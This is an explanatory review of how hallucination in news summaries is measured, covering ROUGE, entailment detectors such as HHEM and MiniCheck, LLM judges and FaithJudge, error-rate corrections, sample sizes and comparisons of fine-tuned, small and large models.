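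Suppose the reference for the bridge story is "The Humber Bridge will close to lorries on Saturday night for road repairs." Summary B wrongly describes the closure as applying to all traffic, but it shares 12 words with the reference in the same order and scores 0.89. Summary A, which is faithful but worded differently, shares 8 and scores 0.55.

Zhang and colleagues compared ROUGE-L with their raters' faithfulness scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two measures put every pair of systems in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Tau was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail but −0.27 on XSum. Ignoring ties, −0.27 means that ROUGE-L scored the less faithful system higher in nearly two thirds of pairs.

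ROUGE-L correlated negatively with faithfulness on XSum because the dataset's reference summaries are unreliable. A model that imitates them, including their unsupported facts, shares more words with them and so scores higher. Four other measures that rely on the references also correlated negatively with faithfulness on XSum, from −0.08 to −0.23. The same references scored well on coherence, and there ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.71 with the raters. Even on CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L wrongly favoured the fine-tuned summarisers over the large language models, so it is a poor tool for comparing the two.

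### Detectors that compare the summary with the article

Entailment-based detectors, as Tam and colleagues describe them, check whether each sentence of a summary follows from the article. They build on models trained on pairs of short texts, which people have labelled for whether the first implies the second. Because articles are much longer than these texts, SummaC, an early detector of this kind, scores each summary sentence against each article sentence and combines the scores. This can go wrong when the support for a summary sentence is spread across several article sentences. For example, "Cars can cross the Humber Bridge on Saturday night" follows from the bridge story only when its first two sentences are read together.

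The company Vectara built the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) by training a small Microsoft language model on entailment data and then fine-tuning it on summaries, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. HHEM scores a summary against its source text from 0 (unsupported) to 1 (fully supported). Vectara counts a summary as hallucinated if it scores 0.5 or less.

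Vectara's *HHEM 2.1* gives an example about the film *Boyhood*. The source describes the plot and the years of filming, and the summary adds the names of a director and two writers. The first open version of HHEM passed this summary with a score of 0.98, but version 2.1 flagged it with a score of 0.26.

HHEM-2.1-Open, the free edition of version 2.1, did worse in later tests. Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* divided RAGTruth's news summaries into groups by article length. The free edition caught at most 37.7% of the hallucinated summaries in any group, and their median score was at least 0.643, which counts as a pass. The commercial HHEM-2.3 caught at least 75.8% in every group. Vectara sells HHEM-2.3 and benefits from a wide gap, but it had no obvious reason to make its free model look this weak.

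*MiniCheck* (2024) introduced small detectors that give a verdict on each sentence, but a sentence can contain several claims. One summary, for example, says that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, "but experts disagree". The commentator in the source disagrees about labour but agrees about weather, so one of the sentence's four claims, that experts disagree about weather, is wrong.

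To train a model to notice such errors, the MiniCheck researchers had GPT-4 write artificial examples:

1. GPT-3.5 split a sentence into its separate claims.
2. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote two statements that supported it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 wrote a document containing all the statements, which therefore supported the original sentence.
4. GPT-4 wrote the document again with one statement missing, so that it no longer did.

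The MiniCheck paper scores detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported sentences caught and the share of supported ones passed. Random guessing and passing every sentence both score 50%. Across ten datasets, the best MiniCheck model reached 74.7% and GPT-4 reached 75.3%. Running MiniCheck on the whole test cost $0.24, compared with $107 for GPT-4. Splitting sentences into claims before checking them multiplied the cost by two to four and did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points, while the best MiniCheck model lost 1.4.

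### General language models as judges

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to give a verdict. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash an article and a summary. The prompt asked for a short explanation and the exact words in the summary that the article didn't support, or "none" if there weren't any. Any answer other than "none" counted as a hallucination.

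The two judges agreed with the existing human labels on 86% to 89% of summaries in two news collections. These figures are plain accuracies, which can make a detector look better than it is. In the larger collection, only 18.4% of summaries contained a hallucination, so a detector that passed every summary would have been 81.6% accurate.

Some of the judges' apparent mistakes may be mistakes in the labels. Atasoy and colleagues had two people review cases of disagreement. Where both models contradicted the original label, the reviewers agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in one collection and 55 of 63 in the other. But the reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' explanations before deciding, which may have swayed them.

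A judge may also rely on what it learned in training instead of the article. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) tested this with Wikipedia articles and altered versions that contained false claims. For an altered article, the summary that repeats the false claim is the consistent one. GPT-4o-mini scored the true but unsupported summary higher in about 3% of these cases. With unaltered articles, it scored the unsupported summary higher only 0.2% of the time. News could cause the same problem, since it often reports changes that happened after the judge was trained.

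Ramprasad and Wallace found that adding an empty, harmless sentence to a summary could raise the score smaller detectors gave it, sometimes by more than correcting a real error did. GPT-4o-mini's scores hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues also used four methods that split a summary into claims and look for support in external sources. They reserve the term "genuine hallucination" for a claim that no credible source can verify. HHEM and MiniCheck instead check claims against the source article, so they would flag the bridge's opening date even though it is correct.

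Researchers can also combine verdicts from several checks. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) describes a judge for summaries of financial texts that uses a list of ten error types, such as swapped names and dropped negations. GPT-4.1 checks each summary twice, and the summary is flagged if either check finds an error. This catches more errors than a single check but also produces more false alarms.

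### Accuracy on different models' summaries

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested many of these detectors on the same collections. The table shows balanced accuracy for verdicts on whole summaries. The first collection contains summaries by fine-tuned BART, PEGASUS and T5 models, and the other two contain summaries by chat models. All the LLM judges in the table used the same prompt.

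| Detector | Fine-tuned summarisers | RAGTruth | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1-Open, 110 million parameters | 76.6% | 64.4% | 52.6%* |
| MiniCheck, 355 million | 74.2% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck, 7 billion | 79.9% | 79.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge | 60.8% | 63.7% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge | 79.2% | 81.3% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 80.4% | 85.1% | 62.5%* |
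| o3-mini as judge | 82.6% | 83.2% | 63.3% |

*Bao and colleagues used this detector to select FaithBench's passages.

HHEM-2.1-Open was 12 points less accurate on summaries from RAGTruth's chat models than on those from the fine-tuned summarisers, even though its training data included part of RAGTruth. GPT-4o was about 5 points more accurate on the chat models' summaries. A study that used HHEM to compare the two kinds of summariser would therefore measure them with unequal accuracy.

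HHEM did little better than chance on FaithBench. This is partly because the benchmark uses passages on which HHEM and four other detectors often disagreed. But Bespoke-MiniCheck and o3-mini, which were not used to select the passages, also did badly. When Tamber and colleagues first split the summaries into claims, HHEM's score rose to 66.7% on FaithBench but fell to 73.2% on summaries from the fine-tuned summarisers.

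The collections also differ in their articles and annotators, so the type of model may not explain all of these gaps. *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization* (Tang, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) offers a closer comparison because it groups summaries from the same news datasets by the age of the model. On CNN/DailyMail, detectors were about 10 percentage points less accurate on summaries from BART, PEGASUS and T5 than on those from older systems, which made cruder errors such as repetition. The accuracy of one detector based on questions and answers fell from 80.3% to 61.6%. There was no such pattern on XSum.

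Tang and colleagues also looked for each detector's best cut-off score. It was always higher on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum, where heavy rewording lowered the scores of even correct summaries. A single cut-off such as 0.5 may therefore be too lenient for CNN/DailyMail or too harsh for XSum.

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) found the same sensitivity to wording in five detectors, including GPT-4-Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. The detectors tended to reject correct claims that reworded the source heavily, and they caught only about half of the unsupported claims among the summary claims that copied the most. GPT-3 copied more from BBC articles than BRIO, which reworded more, so an automatic count would probably exaggerate GPT-3's advantage, possibly by a lot.

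A detector's bias can also depend on the size of the model it evaluates. On RAGTruth's recent news stories, GPT-4-Turbo overestimated the error rates of models with about 7 billion parameters by 7.3 percentage points, but those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 by only 0.8. Balanced accuracy doesn't reveal such problems. On a set of answers to experts' questions, GPT-4-Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck had roughly the opposite rates and the same balanced accuracy.

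Automatic detectors seem more reliable when the differences between models are large. When human labels showed a statistically significant difference between two systems, none of the five detectors showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

### FaithJudge

Tamber and colleagues' own method, FaithJudge, shows an LLM judge hallucinations that people have already marked in several models' summaries of the same article. The prompt contains the article, the marked summaries and the new summary. If the new summary repeats a misreading that annotators have found before, the judge has an example to compare it with.

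FaithBench has ten summaries of each passage, so the researchers gave the judge nine annotated summaries and tested it on the tenth. OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with this method. The best judge without annotated examples reached 68.8%.

The 84% is the average of two rates. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with an unwanted hallucination (81.3%) and passed 176 of the 203 consistent summaries (86.7%). The average leaves out 151 summaries whose worst label was "questionable" or "benign". FaithJudge flagged 38 of the 67 questionable summaries and 34 of the 84 benign ones, so its verdicts match neither a strict rule against all additions nor a lenient one.

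The method works only for articles with annotated summaries, and a new model may make a mistake that none of the earlier models made. The number of responses flagged also depends on which model is the judge. Tamber and colleagues had three models judge the same 511 responses by Gemini 2.0 Flash, including both summaries and answers to questions. Gemini itself flagged 31 of them, o3-mini flagged 52 and Llama 4 Maverick flagged 71.

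Gemini's low count seems to reflect a tendency to flag fewer responses in general, rather than favouritism. It flagged only 29 of o3-mini's responses, while o3-mini flagged 64 of its own. Vectara has nonetheless warned of an "echo chamber" when language models judge one another.

### From the reported rate to the true rate

A detector's reported hallucination rate mixes real hallucinations with false alarms. Let *h* be the true rate, *s* the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector catches, and *f* the share of consistent summaries that it wrongly flags. Then

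reported rate = *s* × *h* + *f* × (1 − *h*)

On FaithBench, FaithJudge flags a share *s* = 0.813 of the summaries that contain hallucinations and a share *f* = 27/203, or 0.133, of those that don't. If a model hallucinates in 5% of its summaries, its reported rate would be 0.813 × 0.05 + 0.133 × 0.95, or about 17%. In 1,000 summaries, the detector would flag 41 of the 50 with hallucinations and 126 of the 950 without, so three quarters of its flags would be wrong. A model that hallucinates twice as often, in 10% of its summaries, would have a reported rate of about 20%, only slightly higher.

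False alarms inflate the reported rate most when errors are rare. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows the same effect in content moderation, where most posts break no rule. As errors become more common, missed hallucinations start to outweigh false alarms, and the reported rate goes from too high to too low. With FaithJudge's figures, this happens at a true hallucination rate of about 42%. Consistent with this, FaithJudge flagged fewer summaries than the annotators did for Command-R, Mistral and Qwen, three of the worst models in FaithBench.

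If *s* and *f* are known, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

*h* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it for imperfect medical tests. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out that the correction gives a negative rate when the reported rate is lower than the false alarm rate. FaithJudge flagged 10 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 150 summaries of RAGTruth articles, or 6.7%. Correcting this rate with the FaithBench figures gives a hallucination rate of about −10%.

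This is probably because FaithBench's hard passages cause more false alarms than ordinary articles do. The 17% and 20% above illustrate the arithmetic, but they are therefore probably too high for everyday news.

A proper correction needs human labels for summaries like those in the test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to include the uncertainty of these labels in the final margin of error. In one of its examples, getting a 95% interval less than 10 percentage points wide takes about 200 labelled cases, even with unlimited test data. An interval of about 10 points is too wide to distinguish a hallucination rate of 3% from one of 5%.

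Correcting two models' hallucination rates with the same false alarm rate can make a comparison worse. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations by either model. A fine-tuned summariser that rewords heavily has a true hallucination rate of 5%, and the detector's false alarm rate on its output is 13%. For a chat model that copies more, both rates are 8%. The detector would report hallucination rates of 16.4% for the summariser and 13.8% for the chat model, wrongly ranking the summariser as worse. If a researcher corrects both with a shared false alarm rate of 10%, the estimates become 9.1% and 5.4%, which keeps the wrong order and widens the gap.

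Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that LLM judges marked one model's biology exam answers much more accurately than another's. Applying the same correction to both models gave a confident result in favour of the wrong one.

Godbole and Jia ran into a similar failure with summaries. They measured Bespoke-MiniCheck's accuracy on GPT-3.5-Turbo's output and used it to correct the rates of the other five models in RAGTruth. On the CNN/DailyMail articles, the average error in the estimated rates rose from 4.5 to 65.6 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo had made too few mistakes for them to measure how many the detector would catch. Adjusting the detector's cut-off score instead reduced the average error to 2.3 points.

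### How many articles a comparison needs

Even a perfect detector would need many articles to tell two good models apart. If their true rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the usual estimate of the number of articles per model is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false positive at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power). To distinguish hallucination rates of 3% and 5%, the formula requires about 1,500 articles per model. RAGTruth, with 943 news articles, and FaithBench, with 75 passages, are both smaller than that.

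An imperfect detector sharply raises the number of articles needed to tell two models apart. At its FaithBench error rates, FaithJudge would report true hallucination rates of 3% and 5% as 15.3% and 16.7%, and distinguishing them would take about 11,400 articles per model. The number falls somewhat if both models summarise the same articles, because an article that is difficult for one tends to be difficult for the other. Larger differences take far fewer articles to detect. With perfect labels, about 70 are enough to distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 20%.

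## Automatic comparisons of fine-tuned, small and large models on the same articles

When people rated the summaries, fine-tuned models did far worse than instruction-tuned ones on XSum but about as well on CNN/DailyMail. Two studies from 2025 repeated the comparison on thousands of articles, using software to score the summaries. In both, fine-tuned summarisers with a few hundred million parameters scored about as well as larger chat models, some at least a hundred times their size. However, the gaps between the models' scores are small, and often smaller than the software's errors.

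### Seven systems on short BBC articles

Gilhuly and Shahzad, of the Royal Bank of Canada, started with the 11,500 English test articles in XL-Sum. They removed articles of more than 400 words because they were too long for the smallest model, and articles of fewer than 100 words because their reference summaries very often contained facts missing from the article. This left 6,370 articles.

Two of the seven systems were fine-tuned summarisers: BART-large, trained on CNN and Daily Mail stories, and T5-small, a smaller sequence-to-sequence model whose fine-tuning data is undisclosed. Four were chat models, all given the same instruction to write a summary of one or two sentences. The seventh, TextRank, is an older algorithm that gives the highest scores to sentences that resemble many others in the article, then copies out the top two as its summary.

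GPT-3.5-Turbo scored the summaries in two ways. The first was a yes/no question test, in which the hallucination score is the share of questions the model could answer from the summary but not from the article. In the second, the model listed the facts in the summary and marked each one true or false against the article. Fact consistency is the share of facts marked true.

| System | Hallucination score (lower is better) | Fact consistency (higher is better) | Average words |
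|---|---|---|---|
| TextRank | 0.096 | 0.879 | 51.5 |
| T5-small | 0.077 | 0.876 | 45.2 |
| BART-large | 0.071 | 0.876 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.099 | 0.872 | 52.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.110 | 0.874 | 61.5 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.103 | 0.854 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.078 | 0.899 | 39.0 |
| Reference summaries | 0.181 | 0.686 | 20.6 |

BART-large has the lowest hallucination score. GPT-3.5-Turbo has the highest fact consistency, but it scored its own summaries. Falcon-40B has the lowest fact consistency of the seven systems, although it is the largest model whose size is known. Its training used 1 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), compared with about 15 trillion for Llama3-8B, so size alone can't explain its poor result.

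A content filter on Microsoft's service blocked 388 articles for GPT-3.5-Turbo, mostly stories about violent crime, so the systems did not summarise exactly the same set. Even so, with this many articles, chance can explain differences of only about a point, and mistakes by the judge are a much bigger problem.

### How often the judge was wrong

Gilhuly and Shahzad tested the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, by giving it the facts it had extracted from a summary and asking whether that same summary supported them. A perfect judge would accept every fact, because a text is always consistent with itself unless it contains a contradiction. GPT-3.5-Turbo accepted between 86.5% and 93.9% of the facts, depending on which system had written the summary.

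The question method did worse on a similar test. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote an answer key along with its questions, and the answers it later gave from the summary matched the key only 83% to 87% of the time. Some of the mismatches came from badly formatted keys or missing answers, which reduced the score for that summary to zero.

The judge thus failed on roughly one fact in ten even when given the right answer, while the best and worst systems differ by only 4.5 points in fact consistency. Gilhuly and Shahzad conclude that identifying the most consistent system would require a more accurate evaluation.

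TextRank gives another rough measure of the judge's false alarms. It copies whole sentences from the article, so it can't add facts, though a sentence taken out of context can still mislead. Its true hallucination score should be close to zero, but the judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo, gave it 0.096. In nearly one case in ten, the judge could answer a question from the copied sentences but not from the full article.

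The models differ little when measured against that baseline. BART-large, T5-small and GPT-3.5-Turbo all scored better than TextRank, and the other three chat models scored at most 1.4 points worse. Only the reference summaries, at 0.181, scored clearly worse than text copied from the article. A human evaluation by Hasan and colleagues supports that result. In their sample of XL-Sum's English references, 37% contained information that a reader could not infer from the article.

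Subtracting TextRank's 0.096 from every score would not give the true rates, because the judge's false alarm rate varies between systems. BART-large's total score is 0.071, so its false alarm rate can hardly exceed 0.071, which is lower than TextRank's.

Checking each summary against itself allows a separate correction for each system. For example, the judge accepted 92.1% of Llama3-8B's facts when comparing them with the summary and 87.4% when comparing them with the article. The difference of 4.7 points is a rough estimate of how much of the summary the article does not support. Gilhuly and Shahzad published both scores but not the difference. The table gives the differences in percentage points, with the equivalent figures for the question method.

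| System | Question method | Fact method |
|---|---|---|
| BART-large | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| T5-small | 1.7 | −1.1 |
| TextRank | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 6.8 | 4.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 7.3 | 5.6 |
| Reference summaries | 22.5 | 25.3 |

After this correction, GPT-3.5-Turbo no longer leads in fact consistency. The two fine-tuned summarisers and TextRank do better than all four chat models by both methods. TextRank scores 0.9 on the fact method, close to the expected zero.

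The correction probably makes the chat models look worse than they are. A fact is harder to find in an article of several hundred words than in a summary of 50, and harder still if the summary has reworded it. The judge also scored a separate set of high-quality summaries written by people. Their hallucination score was 0.130, worse than any of the seven systems, and their fact consistency was 0.856, about the same as Falcon-40B's. Either those writers added a lot of outside knowledge or the judge often failed to recognise reworded facts.

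The fine-tuned summarisers had an advantage here because they reworded very little. Gilhuly and Shahzad also calculated ROUGE-L between each summary and its article, which measures how much wording they share. BART-large scored 0.321 and T5-small 0.290, about the same as TextRank's 0.291. Mistral-7B scored 0.240 and Llama3-8B 0.211, even though their summaries were at least as long.

Copying can produce a summary that is consistent but of little use. One article described plans for a Robin Hood attraction in Sherwood Forest, with a visitor centre and a medieval-style castle. BART-large's summary began "The privately-funded venture could be open by spring 2015" and did not explain what the venture was. TextRank copied two quotations, one from the chair of a working group on Nottingham Castle and one from the chairman of a council committee.

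### Two fine-tuned summarisers among 19 small models

*Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, by Xu, Chen and colleagues, tests a broader range of models and uses a different kind of judge. It compares 19 general models of fewer than 4 billion parameters with two fine-tuned summarisers, BRIO and "Pegasus-Large". It uses 500 articles from each of four collections: CNN/DailyMail, XSum, Newsroom (which draws on 38 publishers) and a new set of BBC stories from January to March 2024. The researchers added the new stories because some models might have seen the older ones in training.

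The general models had to summarise each article in two sentences. The researchers then used HHEM-2.1-Open to classify each summary as consistent or inconsistent. They also used BERTScore to measure how close each summary was in meaning to summaries by two models with about 70 billion parameters. They treat this closeness as a sign of whether a summary covers the main points and reads well. The table shows some of the results, averaged over the four collections.

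| Model | Parameters | Consistent summaries | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus-Large | 568 million | 99.9% | 62.1 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 3.8 billion | 96.7% | 74.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B (base) | 1.5 billion | 96.5% | 71.4 |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | 96.1% | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B (instruction-tuned) | 3.2 billion | 94.7% | 74.4 |
| BRIO | 406 million | 94.3% | 69.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (instruction-tuned) | 1.2 billion | 92.4% | 72.2 |
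| GPT-Neo-1.3B (base) | 1.3 billion | 88.1% | 57.3 |
| LiteLlama (base) | 460 million | 64.1% | 39.2 |

Pegasus-Large had by far the fewest flagged summaries, 2 of 2,000. Xu and colleagues explain that it often copied sentences from the article, unlike the XSum-trained PEGASUS, which human raters found faithful only 57% of the time. Its BERTScore was lower than most of the small models' scores because the copied sentences sometimes left out the main point.

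BRIO is a better test of a fine-tuned summariser, since its BERTScore is close to those of the good small models. Phi-3-Mini's lead of 2.4 points over BRIO has a margin of error of about 1.3, so it is probably not due to chance. But BRIO has about a ninth of Phi-3-Mini's parameters and did better than most of the general models close to its size. The researchers recommend BRIO and Qwen2-0.5B as the best choices under a billion parameters.

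This version of BRIO was trained on CNN/DailyMail, and 94.8% of its summaries of XSum articles passed HHEM. Human raters gave the version trained on XSum's own reference summaries a faithfulness score of only 0.58 on XSum articles. The two figures come from different judges, but the gap is wide enough that the difference in training summaries probably explains much of it.

A summary can be consistent with its article and still be poor. GPT-Neo-1.3B, an older base model, passed the consistency check on 88.1% of its summaries, about the same rate as the instruction-tuned Qwen2-0.5B. But Xu and colleagues report that the GPT-Neo models often missed key points and sometimes repeated themselves.

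Whether a fine-tuned summariser scores higher can also depend on the detector. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (Wang, Wang and Xu, 2026) tested Llama 3 8B and PRIMERA, a specialised summariser, on Multi-News, where each summary covers several articles. PRIMERA scored higher with the MiniCheck detector (63.1 to 60.5), but Llama scored higher with two others, AlignScore (59.0 to 53.3) and FaithLens (68.5 to 64.5).

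These gaps are small compared with the effect of selecting among a model's outputs. Wang and colleagues had each model write several summaries of the same articles, then built a final summary from the sentences that scored best for relevance and factual support without repeating one another. MiniCheck scores rose by more than 22 points for both models. Part of that gain may come from picking sentences that detectors score highly regardless of accuracy, since an automatic factuality score helped choose them. But in a blind test, people also rated the selected summaries higher for factual consistency, though slightly lower for coherence.

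### Small models against models with 70 billion parameters

Xu and colleagues also compared their better small models with larger ones on the 500 BBC articles from 2024. The table also includes their results for the two fine-tuned summarisers on the same articles. The margins of error reflect only sampling error.

| Model | Consistent summaries | Margin of error | Flagged, out of 500 | Average words |
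|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pegasus-Large | 100% | – | 0 | – |
| Qwen2-72B | 98.4% | ±1.1 | 8 | 86 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 97.6% | ±1.3 | 12 | 51 |
| ChatGLM3 | 96.0% | ±1.7 | 20 | 59 |
| Llama3-70B | 95.8% | ±1.8 | 21 | 71 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.6% | ±1.8 | 22 | 70 |
| Qwen2-7B | 95.6% | ±1.8 | 22 | 59 |
| BRIO | 95.4% | ±1.8 | 23 | – |
| Mistral-7B | 93.0% | ±2.2 | 35 | 60 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 92.4% | ±2.3 | 38 | 41 |

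The researchers conclude that the best small models match the 70-billion-parameter ones. The results are consistent with that but don't rule out a modest difference. Phi-3-Mini scored 1.8 points higher than Llama3-70B, with a margin of error of 2.2, and 0.8 points lower than Qwen2-72B, with a margin of error of 1.7. If one of these models had half the error rate of another, say 2% instead of 4%, a test on 500 articles would probably miss the difference.

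Larger Qwen2 models seem to write more consistent summaries. On these articles, the instruction-tuned version with 0.5 billion parameters scored 89.6% for consistency, and the versions with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion scored 92.4%, 95.6% and 98.4%. The 6-point gap between the 1.5-billion and 72-billion versions is well outside its margin of error of 2.6 points. But Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, did better than Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, so size is a poor guide when comparing models from different developers.

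HHEM may also have missed more hallucinations in longer summaries. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025), Zhang, Wang and Meng ran it on labelled summaries from HaluEval. It caught only 32.2% of those with hallucinations and passed 79.4% of those without. They attribute the misses to HHEM giving the whole summary a single score, so one wrong sentence among mostly correct ones may not pull the score below the cut-off. Qwen2-72B wrote the longest summaries in the table, so it may have benefited most from this, though longer summaries also give a model more chances to make a mistake.

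The absolute rates mean little, as the figures for Mistral-7B show. HHEM flagged 7% of its summaries in the BBC test, while RAGTruth's annotators found hallucinations in 65% of the summaries by a model of the same name. Hallucinations that HHEM missed can explain only part of the gap. On RAGTruth's news articles, the free edition of HHEM caught at best 38% of the hallucinated summaries. At that rate, and with no false alarms, 7% flagged would mean that about 18% contained a hallucination. RAGTruth's news summaries were also about twice as long, and the articles, prompts and possibly the version of Mistral differed.

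Even the same detector can give very different rates in different tests. Zhang, Wang and Meng used HHEM to compare ten open-weight models on HaluEval. The detector flagged 25% of the summaries by Gemma 7B, the best model, 35% of those by a version of Mistral-7B, and 45% and 46% of those by the two smallest, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The smallest models again did worst, but every rate was several times higher than for comparable models in the BBC test.

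### Twenty models rated by people and by Claude

*Unraveling the Capabilities of Language Models in News Summarization* (2025), by Odabaşı and Biricik, found a much wider gap between small and large models. They compared Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 with 17 open-weight models of up to about 11 billion parameters. They tested no fine-tuned summarisers and chose not to fine-tune any models, partly because they thought training on the datasets' poor reference summaries might make the models worse.

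The study used 1,000 articles from each of CNN/DailyMail, Newsroom and XSum. Content filters blocked some articles for the proprietary models, so the researchers dropped those articles for every model, which left 827, 923 and 938. For the remaining articles, they measured only how similar the summaries were to the reference summaries. The evidence on hallucination comes from much smaller samples, which five volunteers and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet rated for faithfulness from 1 to 5. Each score for a model on a dataset is an average of five ratings.

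The table averages the faithfulness scores over the three datasets for some of the models, which had no example summaries in the prompt.

| Model | People | Claude 3 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Zephyr-7B | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.7 | 4.7 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 2.3 | 4.8 |
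| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 2.2 | 3.5 |

People rated all three proprietary models at least one point above the best open-weight ones. If individual ratings typically fall about a point either side of a model's average, differences of less than about 0.7 could be chance, so the gap is probably real. Within the Qwen1.5 family, ratings rose with size, from 2.2 for the smallest model to 3.1, 3.3 and 3.7 for the largest. Claude's ratings were higher than people's and placed the small models much closer to the proprietary ones.

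Some of the low ratings reflect missing or off-task output rather than misread articles. Llama-3-8B-Instruct returned nothing for 203 of the 923 Newsroom articles, and on XSum it often explained how to summarise an article instead of summarising it. Claude gave its XSum summaries 4.8 for faithfulness, while people gave them 1.6. This gap is hard to explain. Claude may have rated better examples than people did, or it may have found nothing false in text that made no claims about the news.

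Phi-3-Mini was among the best models in the HHEM test but scored only 2.9 here, and the two studies ran it differently. Xu and colleagues had every model choose the most probable next token at each step, cut off the output at the first line break, and removed unfinished sentences. Odabaşı and Biricik kept each model's default settings, which can make the output more random, and removed only the kinds of irrelevant text they recognised. They noticed that Phi-3-Mini tended to repeat itself and to add irrelevant material after finishing a summary. Stopping at a line break would have removed much of that. A publisher could take the same steps, so the HHEM test may be closer to the results it could get from a small model that way, while these ratings may be closer to what it would get without them.

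### Newer models and summaries of several articles

More recent comparisons mostly use summaries that combine several articles, and they do not consistently favour the largest models either. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, tested 13 open-weight models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Each model had to combine articles about the same event from left-wing, centrist and right-wing publishers. The study is mainly about political bias, but it uses AlignScore to check factual consistency.

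Qwen2.5 7B had the highest AlignScore, 0.473, while Qwen2.5 72B scored 0.429. In the Gemma 3 family, the 12B model scored 0.450 and the 27B model scored 0.436. In the Llama 3 family, by contrast, the 70B model scored highest, at 0.455. The smallest model in each family scored lowest, with 0.364 for Qwen2.5, 0.415 for Gemma 3 and 0.357 for Llama 3.

These scores are a doubtful measure of hallucination, because Huang and colleagues compared each summary with each article separately. Suppose one publisher reports the number of people at a protest and another reports the number of arrests. Neither article alone supports a summary that correctly gives both figures. A model that combines articles well could therefore score lower than one that relies on facts all the articles share, and larger models may be better at combining them.

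Among the frontier models of early 2026, the ranking also depended on the measure. Liu and colleagues checked claims with four automatic methods, and none of the five models they tested came first on all four. They found that the models followed the source's order more closely than human writers did and used a less varied vocabulary. Staying this close to the source may make a model's summaries easier for software to verify.

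### Did instruction tuning make small models less consistent?

The 19 small models in the HHEM test include five pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. In every pair, the tuned version had the lower share of consistent summaries.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 94.5% | 89.0% | −5.5 | ±1.7 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 96.5% | 92.5% | −4.0 | ±1.4 |
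| InternLM2 1.8B | 92.5% | 89.5% | −3.0 | ±1.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.2% | 92.4% | −1.8 | ±1.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.2% | 94.7% | −0.5 | ±1.4 |

The paper is inconsistent about Qwen2 1.5B. Its text gives 96.5% as the result for the instruction-tuned version, but its table gives that figure for the base version. The table is probably right, because two other tables in the paper give the tuned version 92.4% on the 2024 BBC articles, which fits an average of 92.5%, not 96.5%.

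Outside Newsroom, fine-tuning lowered the Llama models' scores by more than the averages show. The tuned 3-billion-parameter version scored 93.2% on Newsroom, against 85.6% for the base version, but it scored 3.2 points lower than the base version on average across the other three collections. The 1-billion-parameter version shows the same pattern, with a drop of 3.1 points outside Newsroom.

A difference in the base models may explain why these HHEM results seem to conflict with the human ratings, in which instruction tuning mattered more than size. The base GPT-3 models in the human-rated study often failed to write a summary at all, and on CNN/DailyMail the gap between them and the instruction-tuned models almost closed once the base models had seen five examples. The newer base models in this test mostly managed to write summaries without examples.

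Xu and colleagues stopped the output at the first line break, which may have helped the base models further. A base model often writes a passable summary and then continues with unrelated text. Stopping early would hide that text, which human raters would have penalised.

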